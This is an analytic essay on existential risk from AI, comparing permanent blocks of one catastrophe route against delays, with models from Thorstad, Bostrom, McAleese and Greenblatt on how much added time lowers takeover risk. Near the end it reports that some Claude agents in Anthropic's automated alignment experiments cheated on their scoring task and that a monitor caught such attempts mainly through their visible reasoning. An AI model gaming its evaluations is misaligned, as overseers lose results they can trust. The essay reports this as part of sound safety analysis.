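Blocking A spares the 30% of worlds that A would have ended. Of those, 43.9% go on to survive B, so the block raises the overall chance of survival by 13.2 percentage points. Postponing B by two years helps only the 70% of worlds that get past A. It lowers B's chance of striking them from 56.1% to 45.4%, which adds 7.5 points. Blocking A gains more than this postponement whenever A's chance is above about 20%. If A's chance stays at 30%, postponing B has to last nearly four years to match the block.

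A general delay of two years would raise the chance of survival by the same amount as delaying B alone, provided A's odds stay at 30% whatever its date. If A's odds also fall with time, the general delay is better.

A temporary block gains much less than a permanent one. Suppose filters on AI models keep A closed until 2036, and A still has a 30% chance of striking when they fail. The chance of survival then returns to 30.7%. In the worlds that A would have ended, people get seven more years, or five if B strikes first, but the filters save none of those worlds permanently.

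Assuming that the routes are independent also overstates the gain from blocking A. Soares's point about correlated failures applies here, since a world too careless to stop A may also be too careless to stop B. Suppose B would cause a catastrophe in 80% of the worlds that A would have ended, while B's overall chance stays at 56.1%. Blocking A then gains 6 percentage points instead of 13.2. The chance of survival without the block is also higher, at 37.9%, because the two dangers more often threaten the same worlds.

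Most people find it hard to reason about multiplying probabilities. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give an example in which people have a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% rather than 3.2%. Reducing one risk helps only if people also survive the others, so, all else equal, the risk they are least likely to survive should get the most money.

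In the example with A at 30%, removing one percentage point of risk from B raises the chance of survival by 0.70 points, while removing one from A raises it by 0.44. Blocking A still raises it more than postponing B by two years does, but only because blocking A removes 30 points of risk, while the postponement removes about 11.

Elga and colleagues had 783 people divide an imaginary $100 million among three existential risks. The participants spread the money more evenly than they should have. They accounted fairly well for how much the money would reduce each risk, but not enough for how low the chance of surviving each one already was. Rewording the task to stress survival did not remove the pattern. The error matters less when all the risks are small. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, cutting the larger risk by a percentage point is worth only a tenth more than cutting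 the smaller one by the same amount.

### When every block is only a deferral

Of the 30 worlds in a hundred that A would have ended, blocking it saves about 13 for good and gives the other 17 five more years. The calculation so far includes only the 13. It also leaves out the risk that a world that survives B might be ended by a route C or by others after that.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes this to its limit with a model he adapts from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, each carries the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

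*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% per century, this is worth four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth almost a thousand.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves the risk in every later century unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *fr*. Survival is worth *v* for this century plus an expected *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for later centuries, a total of *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*, which doesn't depend on *r*. For example, halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and the expected future is worth five centuries, so the gain is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only 1 point, but the expected future is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same.

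The gain is so small because a constant risk makes extinction certain eventually. Even removing all of this century's risk would only postpone the same risk by a hundred years, so it is worth one century. In this model, blocking any route only delays extinction, and the gain is the added time.

The later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*, tests whether more favourable assumptions restore the case for reducing existential risk. If the value of each century grows linearly, the gain becomes *fv*/*r*. A 10% cut is then worth half a century at a risk of 20% and fifty centuries at a risk of 0.2%, so a given percentage cut is worth less to someone who thinks the world is more dangerous. If value does not grow and the risk is 20%, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain only five-ninths of a century.

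The same reasoning applies to one route among several. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, reworks Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce biological risk by 1%. They assumed a population of ten billion for a million years, and one of their models gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. But they ignored the other things that could end humanity first. With a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the money reduces biological risk in this century only, it rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The biological risk and the size of the cut are the same in all three estimates, so the whole increase comes from humanity having a shorter expected future and, in the last estimate, from the protection not lasting as long.

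### A short time of perils

The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that risk stays constant. Many people who worry about existential risk think it is high now but will fall sharply if humanity gets through the next few centuries. *High risk, low reward* calls this the *time of perils* hypothesis and traces it to Carl Sagan.

Suppose that the risk is *r* per century for *N* centuries and a much lower *r<sub>l</sub>* afterwards. Let *S* = *v*(1 − *r<sub>l</sub>*)/*r<sub>l</sub>* be the value of the safe future. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

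*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *fr*(1 − *r*)<sup>*N*−1</sup>*S*.

The first part is never worth more than one century. The second is the extra chance of getting through this century, times the chance of getting through the remaining perilous ones, times the value of the safe future. With a risk of 20% during the perils, a 10% cut is worth this many centuries:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
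|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The paper's prose gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but its formula and table both give 16. If the risk were constant, the same cut would be worth a tenth of a century. The time of perils can therefore make the cut over a thousand times more valuable, but only if the perils are short and the risk afterwards is very low.

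*High risk, low reward* illustrates the point with someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long, happy life ahead if they survive. They should spend heavily on lowering the risk. If the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do on the first day, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short. He considers three reasons for expecting it to end and finds none of them strong enough. Nobody has explained how growing wiser would cut humanity's risk by a large factor. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but the worst risks come from new technology, and safety technology can bring dangers of its own. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but a superintelligence that controlled the Earth could almost certainly overcome a few colonists on Mars too.

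However, a footnote leaves out the argument that matters most for AI, which is that AI might end the perils itself by placing civilisation under a single entity able to manage the other risks. That entity would be the aligned superintelligence that preempts the later routes. If it arrives within decades, the perils could last less than a century, and the first column of the table would be too pessimistic.

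*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, raises this possibility and objects more broadly to treating AI as a risk that humanity faces anew every century. Superintelligence may be impossible, or humanity may survive its arrival, and in either case much of the danger would be over. In the terms used earlier, the objection is that Thorstad models a step risk as a state risk. It is a good objection if one system's arrival settles how safe its successors will be, but McAleese disagrees with Cappelen and colleagues about whether it does.

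The reply also argues that uncertainty about the yearly risk raises the chance of a long future. The Stern Review on climate change used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which gives humanity less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting ten thousand years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this figure is at least ten times too high. Anyone who thinks 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should put the chance of lasting ten thousand years at about 18%, mostly because the lower figure might be right.

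For the same reason, the time of perils doesn't have to be likely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. A 10% chance of the most favourable case in the table is worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century under a constant risk. When a reader asked why the figure should be 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the answer was that it was a subjective judgement. Even a 0.5% chance of that case would be worth 0.8 centuries. The size of the credence matters less than which version of the hypothesis receives it, since a 5% chance of perils lasting ten centuries, with a later risk of 0.1%, adds only 0.14 centuries.

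The level of risk in later centuries changes the value of blocking A by a large factor. If B is the last serious danger and each later century carries a risk of 0.1%, the 13.2 points of survival gained by blocking A are worth about 13,000 years of human existence. If each later century carries a risk of 20%, they are worth about 53 years. In both cases, the five extra years in the 17 worlds that B ends add less than one year on average.

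### The second bullet

It seems odd to say that a catastrophe in 2029 would deprive humanity of only five years because another was due in 2034. The philosopher Jeff McMahan faced the same puzzle when he asked what makes death bad. In his example, a young cavalry officer is charging with the Light Brigade when a soldier named Ivan shoots him dead. Had Ivan missed, a second soldier, Boris, would have killed him within seconds. Ivan's shot shortens the officer's life by only seconds, yet his death is plainly a grave misfortune.

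McMahan contrasts the officer with Joe, a twenty-nine-year-old who dies when a bus hits him. Joe had a hidden disease that would have killed him within two months anyway, and the accident does seem to have deprived him of less. McMahan attributes the difference to Ivan and Boris belonging to one chain of causes, the war, while the bus and the disease do not. He proposes judging how bad a death was by removing the whole chain that led to it. The officer would have had a long life ahead of him without the war, while Joe would have had two months without the accident.

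On this account, a takeover in 2029 with a seizure of power due soon after could resemble the officer's death if the same race to build superhuman AI produced both. The takeover would then have deprived humanity of its whole future. A takeover followed by an unrelated asteroid strike would be more like Joe's case.

But McMahan uses a different comparison to decide what to do. If doctors can stop a cancer patient's haemorrhage but can't cure the cancer, they should ask how the patient would fare with the cancer still there. Likewise, someone who can only knock Ivan's rifle aside gives the officer a few more seconds of life, however tragic the officer's death is. A funder who credits blocking A with the value of the whole future makes the same mistake as someone who counts those seconds as a lifetime. An earlier intervention, such as an enforceable agreement to stop the race, could remove both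 dangers and deserve the full credit.

Joe's mother will take little comfort from hearing about the disease, and McMahan thinks she is right to grieve. The accident and the disease together deprived her son of his future, although neither did so alone. The 6 worlds in the first calculation where both routes would have led to catastrophe have the same structure. Their future is worth saving, but saving it requires blocking both routes.

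McMahan admits he has no analysis of the difference between a cause and a mere condition. He counts the war as a cause of the officer's death, but not Ivan's birth or the oxygen in the air. It is also unclear whether the spread of powerful chips is a cause of AI catastrophe or a condition for it. That uncertainty affects how people describe the loss, but not the choice between interventions, which depends on what someone can remove and what would happen if they did.

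### Five more years for everyone alive

On a *person-affecting* view, outcomes matter only for how they affect particular people, and creating new people adds no value. Deferral is worth far more on this view than on one that counts every future generation.

Five more years for eight billion people is about 40 billion years of life, ignoring births and the deaths that would happen anyway. Thorstad puts the cost of saving a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100, and notes that many governments value one at tens of thousands of dollars. The five years are worth $4 trillion at $100 per year of life, and $400 trillion at $10,000. The lower figure is what the same benefit would cost through those charities, if they could provide it on such a scale, while the higher one is closer to what people think their lives are worth.

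Even if B were certain to end the world in 2034, lowering the chance of A by one percentage point would be worth 400 million years of life, or $40 billion at the charity price. That is a large benefit, although it would not improve humanity's long-term survival.

Blocking A is worth more if people might survive B. Suppose the average person would live another 40 years if no catastrophe came. In the example with 10% safety progress, someone whom A would have killed in 2029 has a 56.1% chance of living five more years and a 43.9% chance of living 40, or about 20 years on average. With pure deferral, where B is certain, that person gets only five. On a person-affecting view, pure deferral is therefore worth about a quarter as much as blocking A in the example. Someone who expects a short time of perils and counts all future generations would put that fraction close to zero.

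### If AI would inherit the future

A general delay might harm those same eight billion people, because advanced AI could speed up medicine and people who die during the delay would miss the cures. Longtermists usually answer that even a small cut in the risk of losing the whole future outweighs a few lost years. Matthew Barnett challenges this answer by arguing that an AI takeover, unlike an asteroid that left the planet empty, would leave AI systems that might build their own civilisation. If the lives in it mattered as much as human lives, the takeover would be a disaster for the people it killed but would not destroy most of the future's value. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a preference for the human species, which impartial utilitarians should not have.

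He accepts that a consistent utilitarian could still favour delay, for example by arguing that the AI systems would not be conscious or would cause great suffering, but he complains that people who favour delay seldom argue for these premises. For the people alive today, he thinks delay makes sense if AI is more likely than not to kill everyone, but faster development looks better if the risk is below about 15%.

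One critic replied that equal value is a strong claim that needs evidence. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could be worth much more than a human one or much less, and that nobody has good reason to assume either. But the founders of a civilisation that began with a takeover would have been willing to kill or disempower everyone in pursuit of their goals, which is some evidence that they would treat later beings badly. That justifies valuing such a future somewhat less, but not treating it as worthless.

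Barnett's argument about cures counts against general delay, but much less against a block such as a filter that stops AI models from helping with weapons, because medical research can continue behind the filter. His argument about AI civilisation can make that block more valuable. Suppose A is an engineered pandemic that would leave neither people nor working AI, B is a takeover, and a future run by AI is worth half as much as a human one. Blocking the pandemic then gains something even if the takeover happens later, so its value rises from 13.2 points to 21.6, where a point is a hundredth of the value of a human future. The value of postponing the takeover by two years falls from 7.5 points to 3.7. If an AI future were worth as much as a human one, blocking the pandemic would gain the full 30 points and postponing the takeover would gain none, apart from the extra years of life for the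 people the takeover would kill.

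## Judging whether the added time lowers later risk

The last calculations assumed that route B becomes 10% less dangerous each year, but that happens only if people use the time well. When blocking route A gains five years, some worlds survive B even if nobody does anything useful in that time. A general delay, however, raises the chance of survival only if each added year removes more risk than it adds.

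### What people can do with more time

Some research has to happen in sequence. To learn whether a way of detecting hidden goals still works after further training, researchers have to develop the method, train the model further, and then test the method again. They then choose the next experiment based on the results. Hiring more people lets the field run more of these sequences in parallel but does little to shorten any one of them. If alignment takes many such steps, calendar time may be the field's scarcest resource.

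A delay also gives the field time to grow. McAleese thinks growth would help even if progress depends on a few outstanding people, because the best people in a larger group are likely to be better. He also notes that each researcher may get less done as a field expands.

Researchers today study models that may differ considerably from the first dangerous ones, so some of their results may be irrelevant. Once a developer has a system that is dangerous or nearly so, and holds off on deploying it, researchers can look for faults in that system itself. They can also use it to do alignment research, which could greatly speed up that research but requires people to trust or check its output.

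Governments also need time to make policy, which is partly why a proposal reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) would spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would delay superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which might take decades. An international agreement is one of the main ways to get a long delay, so a pause of a few months could matter mostly because negotiators used it to arrange a longer one.

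Defences against misuse often take longer to deliver than to invent. A vaccine has to pass trials and go into production, and people have to install a software patch before it protects them. But vaccines and patches would do little against a hostile superintelligence, and solving alignment would not stop the owner of an obedient one from seizing power. The safety progress rate therefore differs from route to route, and whether five extra years would lower the risk from B depends on which of these activities protect against B in particular.

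### The argument for buying time

In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many alignment researchers should switch from working on alignment to trying to delay dangerous AI. They estimated that about 20% of the field was doing this and recommended 40–60%. Their main reason was that a delay gives everyone in the field more time, while one person's research adds only that person's work. Those who gain time include the best researchers, who they thought may be 50 to 100 times as productive as the median researcher.

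Suppose the field has 300 people, and five of them each do 100 times as much research as a median researcher. In a year, the field does 795 times as much as one median researcher. A median researcher who spends the year delaying AI by eleven hours would therefore add as much alignment work as they would by doing research. One of the top five would have to delay AI by about 46 days to match a year of their own research, which is why Larsen and colleagues want people with a reasonable chance of being that good to keep doing research.

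This arithmetic shows how small a useful delay can be, but not that a median researcher can cause one. It also applies to speeding things up, so someone whose clumsy outreach makes a laboratory move eleven hours faster has offset a year of research. Larsen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their proposals carry serious risks and would work only if people carried them out extremely well.

They expect laboratories to slow down when their leaders worry about catastrophe and have something concrete to do about it. They recommend discussions with laboratory staff, experiments that show theoretical failures happening in practice, and tests that show when a model is dangerous. Ideally, such a test would reveal misaligned behaviour shortly before deployment, and the developer would stop and warn other developers. Their example is an evaluation project led by Beth Barnes. Four years later, Barnes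 was one of the METR reviewers who doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A delay that depends on such tests is worth less if they may miss the danger.

One objection to working on delay is that the laboratories already care about safety and lack only solutions. Larsen and colleagues reply that not everyone there cares, and that a laboratory without a solution can still publish fewer of its advances. Another objection is that people solve hard problems by working on them, not by hoping that someone else will do so later. Larsen and colleagues answer that delay helps the people already doing that work. This holds as long as enough of those people remain, but it becomes less convincing as a larger share of the field works on delay. Larsen thinks the strongest objection is that slowing the careful developers could let a careless one get ahead, a side effect to weigh against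 any time gained.

The argument also rests on alignment being hard. If current methods would probably work anyway, an extra year of research removes little risk.

### Why a late year is worth more than an early one

Larsen and colleagues think a year gained just before deployment is worth more than a year gained now. Any added year gives the whole field more time, allows more research in sequence, and comes at the end, when there are more researchers and they understand the problem better. But if AI development runs a little slower for several years, most of the added time comes before researchers have powerful AI assistants or know what kind of system they will have to align. A pause at the end gives them both. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that AI assistants would make a year of alignment research five to ten times as valuable as a year in 2022. They also admit that if researchers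 leave alignment to work on delay, the field will understand the problem less well when the extra year comes.

Zach Stein-Perlman considers the same point in *Slowing AI* and adds more institutional reasons. Near the end, officials and company leaders are more aware of the danger and more willing to act. A laboratory can also spend the extra resources needed to make a system safe, known as the *alignment tax*, only once it has the system. But by then more people will be trying to influence events, and the world may be changing too fast for anyone to keep up. He concludes that time near the end is, roughly speaking, more valuable, but that it is unclear how much more, even for a single goal.

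Many of these advantages depend on people realising that little time is left. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for late 2026 moved by more than a year in one quarter, so a government that planned to act in the final year could easily miss it.

Delaying now could also make it harder to delay later. Stein-Perlman thinks it mostly would not, because a policy that slows AI today makes similar policies more likely in future. The exception is a developer's lead, which the developer can use up only once. Bostrom worries that if a pause comes too early, people will decide it was pointless and refuse the next one. Both may be right, but about different policies. A rule that stays in force and becomes stricter as models improve builds habits and institutions, while a six-month moratorium that ends uneventfully may reduce support for another.

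In one of Bostrom's scenarios, safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year until AGI exists. With the finished system to study, researchers then cut it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next year. After that, progress falls back to 5% a year and eventually 2%, because they have already solved the easier problems. At these rates, researchers cut the risk by about 48% in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives, a reduction that would have taken nearly 13 years at the pre-AGI rate.

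Under these assumed rates, if AGI is due in five years and the risk starts at 50%, the best plan in Bostrom's model is to reach AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years, which leaves a risk of 26%. Waiting the five years and then pausing would lower the risk to 20%, but more people would die of other causes in the meantime. A year of waiting before AGI lowers the risk less than a year of pausing would, but its benefit doesn't depend on the pause happening. If competition or politics prevents the pause, the risk is 50% after reaching AGI at once and 39% after waiting the five years.

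### What AI has added to safety research

In 2022, people could only forecast that AI would be useful in alignment research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in April in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how people could supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. A weak model stood in for the people and taught a stronger one. A method scored 0 if the strong model ended up no better than its teacher and 1 if it did as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000.

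The agents' success only partly carried over to new settings. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which they had not worked on, but their second-best method made the coding results worse. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4 in its production system. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore its teacher.

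In August, Anthropic published a second experiment that came closer to real safety training. Claude agents looked for ways to correct ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 then worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%.

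The comparison with human researchers is less informative than it looks, because the six safety researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while the researchers closed 20%. Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal.

The two experiments strengthen the case for late time, mainly for problems where a test can measure success. Anthropic notes that its tests are only proxies for real misalignment, that some failures may be too rare or too new for any test, and that it did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Its monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. It could detect them partly because such attempts still tend to show up in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, which may not be true of later models.

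Anthropic suggests that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to checking them. If the checking has to be done by hand, AI assistants may produce far more results in a year than people can check, and calendar time would again limit progress.

AI also speeds up capabilities research, as METR's October estimate for Anthropic suggests. If safety and capabilities research speed up equally, the dangerous system arrives sooner and researchers have done no more to prepare for it. AI assistance therefore helps most when a developer stops increasing capabilities but continues safety research, as a pause late in development would allow.

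### Greenblatt's plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, links the time available for safety work to how many powerful institutions want it. He describes five situations:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, from its own lead |
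| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | Very little |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The plans differ in political will as well as time, so we can't conclude that each of the ten extra years removes nearly seven percentage points of risk. Under Plan A, governments invest heavily in safety and keep the growth of AI capabilities slow and controlled. If developers under Plan E had ten extra years and nothing else changed, they could spend all ten making AI more capable.

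Bostrom's rates give a rough idea of how much time could lower the risk without the extra political will. If the risk starts at 75% and all ten years come after AGI exists, when time is most valuable, the risk would fall to about 28%, four times Greenblatt's figure for Plan A. The two sets of guesses weren't made to be compared, and a large international effort might make faster progress than Bostrom assumes. Bostrom also assumes that someone is doing the safety work, and hardly anyone is under Plan E.

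A world that could agree on Plan A would probably also be more competent in other ways, so some of the difference in risk may come from that competence rather than from the plan itself. An advocate who wins a ten-year delay by a narrow vote, when the companies that must carry it out oppose it, shouldn't expect the risk to be as low as 7%.

Greenblatt advises concentrating on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most, and building political will if the world is in Plan E. A team that will get only a few months should therefore have its experiments, tests and computing power ready beforehand, because it can't spend the first half of the pause hiring.

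### What accumulates while people wait

McAleese was one of the first to compare the two sides of a delay directly. In 2022, he guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point, which implies that the problem would take about fifty years to solve. He assumed a constant rate because he expected progress to slow as researchers solved the easier problems but speed up as the field grew.

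McAleese weighs this against the dangers that an aligned superintelligence could have prevented. Asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together add only about 0.003% of risk a year, roughly a three-hundredth of the reduction in AI risk. If these were the only other dangers, he says, humanity could wait a thousand years without accumulating much risk. New technologies are more worrying. Using Toby Ord's estimates, he puts the risk this century from engineered pandemics and other man-made dangers apart from AI at about 8%. Spread evenly, that is still less than 0.1 percentage points a year, although the danger could be concentrated in the few years after someone invents a new weapon.

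McAleese says a year's delay stops being worthwhile when it adds more than about one percentage point of other risk. If AI risk is 50%, the limit is closer to two points. AI would later have destroyed half of the worlds that another catastrophe ends during the extra year, so losing them earlier doesn't change the chance of survival. The delay raises survival from 50% to 51% among worlds that get through the year, so overall survival improves if at least about 98% of worlds get through it.

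These estimates leave out the other AI routes. In the invented table used earlier to order the routes, misuse had an 8% chance of becoming irreversible over twelve years, and slow loss of influence had a 24% chance over nine. Those are about 0.7 and 2.7 points a year, which together exceed the two-point limit. With those figures, delaying only superintelligence would lower the chance of survival, provided an aligned superintelligence would have stopped both routes. *AI 2040* describes a delay that lets much other AI use continue, since only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have paid work by the mid-2030s. A delay that also slowed misuse and the replacement of human workers would add less risk each year, so it could stay under the limit much more easily.

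If an aligned superintelligence came before other dangerous technologies, humanity would have to survive only one dangerous transition. McAleese calls hurrying to build one first the reordering strategy, and objects that it gives up the time needed for alignment. He prefers to slow dangerous technologies in general and speed up protective ones, which could change the order without giving up that time but would take far more cooperation.

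### Bostrom's stopping rule

Bostrom asks how long people now alive should want to wait before superintelligence is launched. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, which corresponds to a yearly death rate *m*<sub>0</sub> of 2.5%. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. The yearly death rate then falls to *m*<sub>1</sub>, about 0.07%, and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, a person who wanted to live as long as possible should accept a risk of death of up to 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years, more than the 40 they would have without superintelligence.

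People can also wait for the risk to fall. If it starts at *p*<sub>0</sub> and declines at a continuous rate *r*, then expected remaining life with a launch at time *t* is

(1 − *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>)/*m*<sub>0</sub> + *e*<sup>−*m*<sub>0</sub>*t*</sup>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>)/*m*<sub>1</sub>.

The first part is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. This total is highest if people launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

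(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*).

Suppose the risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by a tenth of its value each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 points. It also gives each person a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that had an even chance of saving them, a loss of about 1.25 points, so waiting is clearly better. After 9.4 years the risk has fallen to 19%. Another year would then remove only about 2 points and add a loss of about the same size, so the waiting should stop. If safety work cuts the risk by only 1% of its value each year, the first year of waiting removes half a point and adds a loss of 1.25, so launching at once is better in Bostrom's model. At that rate, waiting makes sense only while the risk is above 69%.

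When safety progress is slow, the best choice here is often no delay rather than a longer one, because people die during the wait and the added time does little to lower the risk. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because the safety work is soon done.

The results change if people care less about years that are further away. Without discounting, success raises the years people can expect to live from 40 to 1,400, a factor of 35. At a discount rate of 3% a year, those 40 years are worth about 18 years today and the 1,400 about 33, so success is worth less than twice as much as ordinary life. People then have less reason to hurry, and the risk at which they should launch falls from 19% to 15% if safety improves by 10% a year, and from 69% to 37% if it improves by 1%.

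| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait without discounting | Best wait with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

If Bostrom keeps the discount rate but makes life after superintelligence twice as good as life now, the 29-year wait falls to zero and the 11.3-year wait falls to 6.7 years. Any single date from the model mostly reflects its assumptions about safety progress and the value of a longer life.

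The assumption about medicine matters as much as any other. Suppose a successful launch gave people 60 more years of life instead of 1,400. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, then without discounting they should wait until it reached about 6%, which would take nearly 20 years.

Bostrom also tries a version in which nobody knows how dangerous the system is and researchers test it as they work. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results, with no fixed launch date. Testing lengthens the average wait in some of his scenarios. In others it shortens the wait, because good results justify an earlier launch. In one scenario, testing raises the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

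An average also hides disagreements. An 85-year-old may not live through a nine-year wait, while a healthy teenager probably will. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor would usually favour an earlier launch.

### When future generations count

All of Bostrom's results concern people alive now. He leaves the *impersonal* case, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. He does note his earlier argument that, on that view, even very long delays can be best if they make extinction less likely.

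A simple impersonal version needs only one change. For someone who wants humanity to survive and doesn't mind which generation reaches the safe future, what matters is the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity during the wait, not the chance that a given person dies. If that chance is *h*, and a successful launch ends all other dangers, people should launch when AI risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *r*). This is Bostrom's formula with *h* in place of *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> set to zero. Starting from an AI risk of 50%, it gives these waits:

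| Yearly chance that something else destroys humanity | Best wait if AI risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if AI risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 38 years | 170 years |
| 1% | 17 years | 3 months |
| 2.5% | 9 years | None |

The first row is close to McAleese's figure for new technologies other than AI. Its waits are far longer than most people now alive would choose, because individual deaths no longer count as a reason to hurry. In the last row, humanity faces the same yearly danger as one of Bostrom's average people, and the waits are close to Bostrom's.

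The long waits depend on safety progress continuing at the same rate for decades, which is doubtful. If Bostrom is right that progress soon slows to 2% a year, the best wait will often be shorter. A model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Bostrom mentions, gives another reason for caution. In it, faster economic growth can improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raises near-term risk, because richer societies spend more on safety and get through the dangerous period sooner.

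The rate at which other risks accumulate matters more than the exact date when choosing between interventions. Even slow safety research justifies a long delay if other risks accumulate at 0.1% a year, but it justifies almost no delay at 1% a year. At the higher rate, it would be better to put the effort into reducing the other risks or speeding up the research.

### Signs that people are wasting a delay

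No one can observe the yearly fall in the chance of catastrophe. But people can see what developers, researchers and governments are doing with the time, and some signs suggest that risk isn't falling:

- The developer has paused only the release of its models and is still training stronger ones, so the danger grows along with the defences.
- Safety scores are rising on the tests researchers trained the models against, but not on tests they held back or in real use.
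- AI systems are producing alignment results faster than anyone can check them.
- Bad test results don't postpone any launch. Bostrom points out that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers will let the results change their decisions.
- Safety work has made a system reliable enough to sell, but not safe enough for society to benefit from its release. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this a "dangerous valley". A developer in this position has a reason to end the delay just when more work is most needed.
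- Safety staff spend most of their time on compliance paperwork.
- The vaccine, the inspection system or the law that was supposed to be ready by the original date has slipped by as many months as the delay has gained.
- Nobody has said what result would end the delay. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to go into cold water and keeps deciding to do it a little later.

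## Checking how a block changes the other routes

In the running example, route A has a 30% chance of striking and route B has a 56.1% chance. Blocking A raises the chance of survival from 30.7% to 43.9%, assuming the block doesn't change B's chance. With A blocked, survival depends only on B, so each percentage point the block adds to B's chance lowers the chance of survival by a full point. If B's chance rises to 69.3%, the chance of survival falls back to 30.7%, the same as without the block.

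A small change in B's timing is enough to reach that figure. B becomes a tenth less dangerous each year, so if blocking A also brings B forward by two years, from 2034 to 2032, the added danger from B almost exactly cancels the gain. The gain from blocking a less likely route is easier to cancel. If A had only an 8% chance of striking, bringing B forward by seven months would be enough.

### Rivals that catch up

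A block often works by slowing the developers who are willing to listen, who tend to be the careful ones. This shrinks their lead, so a less careful developer may build the decisive system. Yudkowsky's argument about the next developer applies here in a milder form, since the leader still builds its system, but later and perhaps second.

When Larsen and colleagues argued in 2022 for buying time, they gave four replies to this. They guessed that the leading laboratories, mainly OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, were more than six months ahead of less safety-conscious competitors. They thought practices such as outside audits could spread to newcomers, because talented researchers might refuse to work for a company that avoided them. They pointed out that some measures, such as making it harder for new companies to enter, slow the field while lengthening the lead. And they thought most of the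 danger came from the lack of a solution to alignment, so they would accept a lower chance that a careful developer arrives first in exchange for a better chance that a solution exists by then.

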